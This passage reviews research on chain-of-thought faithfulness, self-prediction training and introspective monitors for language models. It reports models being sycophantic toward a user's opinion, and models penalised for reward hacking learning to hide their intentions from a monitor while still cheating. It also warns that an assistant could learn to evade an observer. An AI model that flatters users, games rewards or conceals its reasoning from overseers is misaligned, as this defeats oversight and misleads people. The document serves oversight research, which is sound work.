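In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts apply this kind of reward to a model's chain of thought. Their main version uses planted hints and an AI reader called the simulator:

1. The researchers add a hint, such as a user's opinion or a fake answer key, to a question with two possible answers. The changed input is the same question without the hint.
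2. The model answers both versions.
3. The simulator sees the hinted question, the model's answer and its chain of thought, and predicts the model's answer to the version without the hint. It also predicts without seeing the chain of thought.
4. If the prediction made with the chain of thought is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the text to state the hint's influence openly. It tries up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
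5. Training makes the successful texts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

For each example, training minimises this quantity (apart from a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite):

loss = −R × log p(good) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad))

Here p(good) is the probability that the model writes the successful text and its answer, and p(bad) is the same probability for the failed text. The weight R is 5 when the chain of thought changed whether the simulator was right. The researchers repeat the procedure for up to six rounds.

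The reward does not depend on whether the model ought to follow the hint. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and called the matter minor. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say it was wrong, but would align its answer with her view. It was just as sycophantic as before, but a reader could now predict how it would answer if she hadn't given her opinion.

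Hase and Potts use G-mean, the square root of the g-mean² score, to measure how well the hints' influence is detected. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets and by 35 on the MMLU exam questions. Describing the test to another model, Qwen3-235B, raised its G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. The gains also carried over to new subjects. After training on MMLU questions, the smaller gpt-oss-20b improved from 25% to 72% on medical exam questions with planted hints.

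The gains from training did not carry over to every kind of hint. Some hints argue against an answer, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect. Even when the researchers trained Qwen3-235B on hints of this kind, G-mean on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, while it rose from 34% to 72% for hints that favoured an answer.

### From planted hints to ordinary questions

Hase and Potts also trained models on related questions that contained no hints. A language model wrote these questions by changing the originals, for example by asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. Karvonen and colleagues cite the contrast with the 35-point gain with hints as evidence that strong results of that kind may overstate how well a method works in general.

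The warning is reasonable, but the two figures use different scales. Suppose a hint changes the answer in 20% of cases, and training raises a monitor's true positive rate from 20% to 70% while specificity stays at 95%. G-mean rises 38 points, from 44% to 82%, but accuracy rises only 10 points, from 80% to 90%. The difference between the two settings is therefore probably smaller than the ratio of 35 to 2, though still large.

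Part of the 2-point gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, rather than from its explanations. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved about as much without the chain of thought. On the other two, the chain of thought became more useful, with its contribution to accuracy rising from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3 on the other. On MMLU, training on related questions brought no improvement.

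Another experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why ordinary questions are harder. They moved the hint from the original question to the changed one, so the model had to explain in advance how a hint would affect it. The model learned to guess which hint would appear. If it discussed a fake answer key and the changed question cited a professor, the explanation didn't help. A model explaining a heart diagnosis has the same difficulty, because it has to give the explanation before the reader chooses which fact about the patient to ask about.

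### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues removed this uncertainty by asking the model about a specific change. They used the CHIVE experiments, which edit prompts to find the causes of odd behaviour, as training data. The model sees its own transcript and a proposed edit, and predicts, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such examples and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model ran the investigations of its own behaviour itself, so it could not simply have learned from a stronger investigator.

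Both models improved substantially on investigations held out of training. Their AUROC scores ended within 0.03 of those of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts. This held for ordinary user conversations and for transcripts from PETRI, an automated tool that provokes misbehaviour, although the training data included no PETRI transcripts.

The models also got better at saying whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, though their training included no planted hints. The table gives their accuracy, calculated from the published error rates. The hint had changed the answer in half of the cases, so guessing scores 50%.

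| Model and kind of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, hints on exam questions | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hints on exam questions | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time. The larger model rarely answered yes even after training, so its accuracy understates how well its probabilities separated the cases.

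A yes-or-no prediction only saves having to make the edit, whereas an open-ended explanation could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to write full reports on their behaviour, covering its causes, the supporting experiments and the failed hypotheses.

The results were much weaker. When asked why it had given an answer, Qwen3.5-397B became better at citing the hint only when the hint had mattered, with accuracy rising from 59% to 68%. Qwen3-8B learned to cite the hint almost indiscriminately. After training, it cited the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 82% of cases where it had not. The planted-hint test includes only cases where the hint changed the answer, so it would have shown an improvement from 1% to 84%.

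On the held-out investigations, five AI readers predicted the effects of edits with and without the models' open-ended explanations. The untrained models' explanations didn't help any of them. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently described specific experiments and were often wrong. A developer who had tested only a weak reader would have concluded that the training succeeded.

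### An observer inside the model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an *observer* role to Qwen3.6-27B, separate from the assistant role that talks to users. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant, but training rewards it only for accurate answers about what the assistant did or will do.

In the first stage, the observer learned from two kinds of questions. For some, it had to predict features of the assistant's reply before seeing the reply. For others, the researchers secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the odd style from the reply alone. In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before answering.

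The researchers then tested whether it could detect sycophancy, lies, reward hacking and other misconduct in five evaluations it had not been trained on. The table shows the average AUROC for answers without reasoning.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Similar training, applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
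| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
| Two other models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The observer's training also made the assistant easier to check. Asking the assistant directly now scored 0.892, up from 0.776.

The study attributes part of the observer's lead over the two models in the last row to privileged access, meaning information available inside the model but not to outsiders. Karvonen and colleagues looked for the same advantage by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about themselves and each other. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The observer's lead is also less clear evidence of privileged access than its size suggests, because the two outside models scored well below an ordinary monitor that had not received this training. They may have been poor monitors, or the training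 may have suited them badly.

These results concern verdicts rather than explanations. The 0.907 score comes from the probabilities the observer assigned to fixed answers, and the researchers did not score its free-form answers. When the observer reasoned before stating a probability, it scored 0.823, about the same as an outside monitor. The reward-hacking test had only 40 cases.

### Training for shorter reasoning

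Training models for other purposes can also change how useful their explanations are. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, by Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, examines training that rewards short chains of thought, which take less compute to produce. The researchers trained three open-weight models with three methods. One method teaches a model to follow a length limit given in the prompt, and they tested it at three limits, for a total of 15 combinations.

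The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases. For Olmo3-7B, one method shortened the reasoning by about 70% and reduced NSG from 38.4% to about 21%. But another method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% while NSG rose from 29.8% to 33.1%, so shorter reasoning alone does not explain the losses.

The main cause was that the trained models answered less consistently. Changes in NSG correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) and only moderately with changes in length (0.46). On the diabetes records, the original Olmo3-7B based its answers on blood glucose and named glucose as the deciding factor. After training, with the middle length limit in the prompt, it still named glucose, but its answers no longer reliably depended on it, and NSG on these records fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

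Monitor performance fell less. On a test of sycophancy, no trained model's g-mean² dropped by more than 0.08. But on medical questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain answer, the strictest length limit lowered every model's score by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Its shortened reasoning often still mentioned the colleagues, but as people who agreed with its medical argument, so the monitor had no reason to suspect that they had influenced the answer.

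### More faithful or only more predictive

Lewis-Lim and colleagues show that NSG can fall because the model's answers have changed, even if its explanations are no less informative. When NSG is the training target, it can also rise without the explanations becoming more informative. Suppose physicians correctly predict 70 of the heart model's 100 answers without explanations and 79 with them. After training, they predict 80 without and 89 with. The explanations still add nine correct predictions, but NSG rises from 0.30 to 0.45 because fewer errors remain to correct. The model is now easier to predict, but its explanations may be no better. A predictable model is easier to oversee, but this one could have become predictable by answering "heart disease" for nearly everyone.

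Even when the text itself improves prediction, it may not describe what produced the answer. In the doughnut example, the trained model may still be swayed by the user's opinion as before and have learned to add a sentence admitting it. Or training may have changed how the model reaches its answer, so that it now works out its own view, writes that it will defer, and then follows what it has written. In the second case, the explanation is faithful because training made the model's process match it. Deleting the sentence about deferring and letting the model continue would help distinguish the two cases. If the answer changed to yes, the sentence was helping to produce the original answer.

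A post-hoc explanation can't become faithful in this way, because the model has already answered. Karvonen and colleagues' trained models predicted their own behavior no better than another model given the same data, so they seem to have learned general knowledge of the model's habits. That knowledge can be very useful to an overseer, but it gives little reason to treat the model's explanation as a first-hand report of its own computation.

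### Rewarding approval instead

A developer could instead reward explanations that readers approve of, which is easier because nobody has to run the model on a changed input. But several experiments have found that people's ratings of explanations do not track how well the explanations help them predict a model. If a model's answer depended on a patient's age, a cardiologist might still prefer "the flat ST segment decided it" to "his age tipped the balance", and training on her approval would then favour the false explanation. If the reward depended on her predictions instead, the ST explanation would earn less when it led her to wrongly predict the model's answer for a younger man.

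Penalising what a monitor flags has a similar fault. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for reward hacking in their chains of thought. The models learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant because the assistant could likewise learn to evade the observer.

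Rewarding correct predictions is safer because they can be checked against the model's actual behaviour. But it can still favour explanations that work for only one reader. Hase and Potts allow ten rewrites per failed text, and some may succeed by luck. If each uninformative rewrite had a one-in-five chance of leading the simulator to the right answer, ten attempts would produce an accepted text in 89% of such cases (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

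### Checking for real improvement

A developer can check for this problem by testing the trained explanations on AI readers that were not used in training, including some stronger than the original reader. If only the original reader improves, the wording probably suits only that reader. If weak readers improve and strong ones get worse, as happened with the open-ended explanations, the explanations probably contain confident guesses that strong readers would do better to ignore.

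The test questions should also differ in kind from those used in training. New hints and new exam subjects are a start, but Hase and Potts found no transfer in either direction between hints and ordinary related questions. The yes-or-no training of Karvonen and colleagues did transfer to a different kind of question, from odd behaviour in conversations to planted hints. For the heart model, a developer who had trained on changes to age and cholesterol could test changes to the wording of the record or the order of its fields.

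All the readers in these four studies were AI systems. A hospital could test whether trained explanations help physicians by showing one group the explanations from before training, a second group those from after it, and a third group none. The test should use only cases where training didn't change the model's answer to either the original record or the changed one, so that any difference between the first two groups comes from the text. If AI readers improve and the physicians don't, the hospital could still use the trained explanations for automated screening but would have no reason to show them to physicians.
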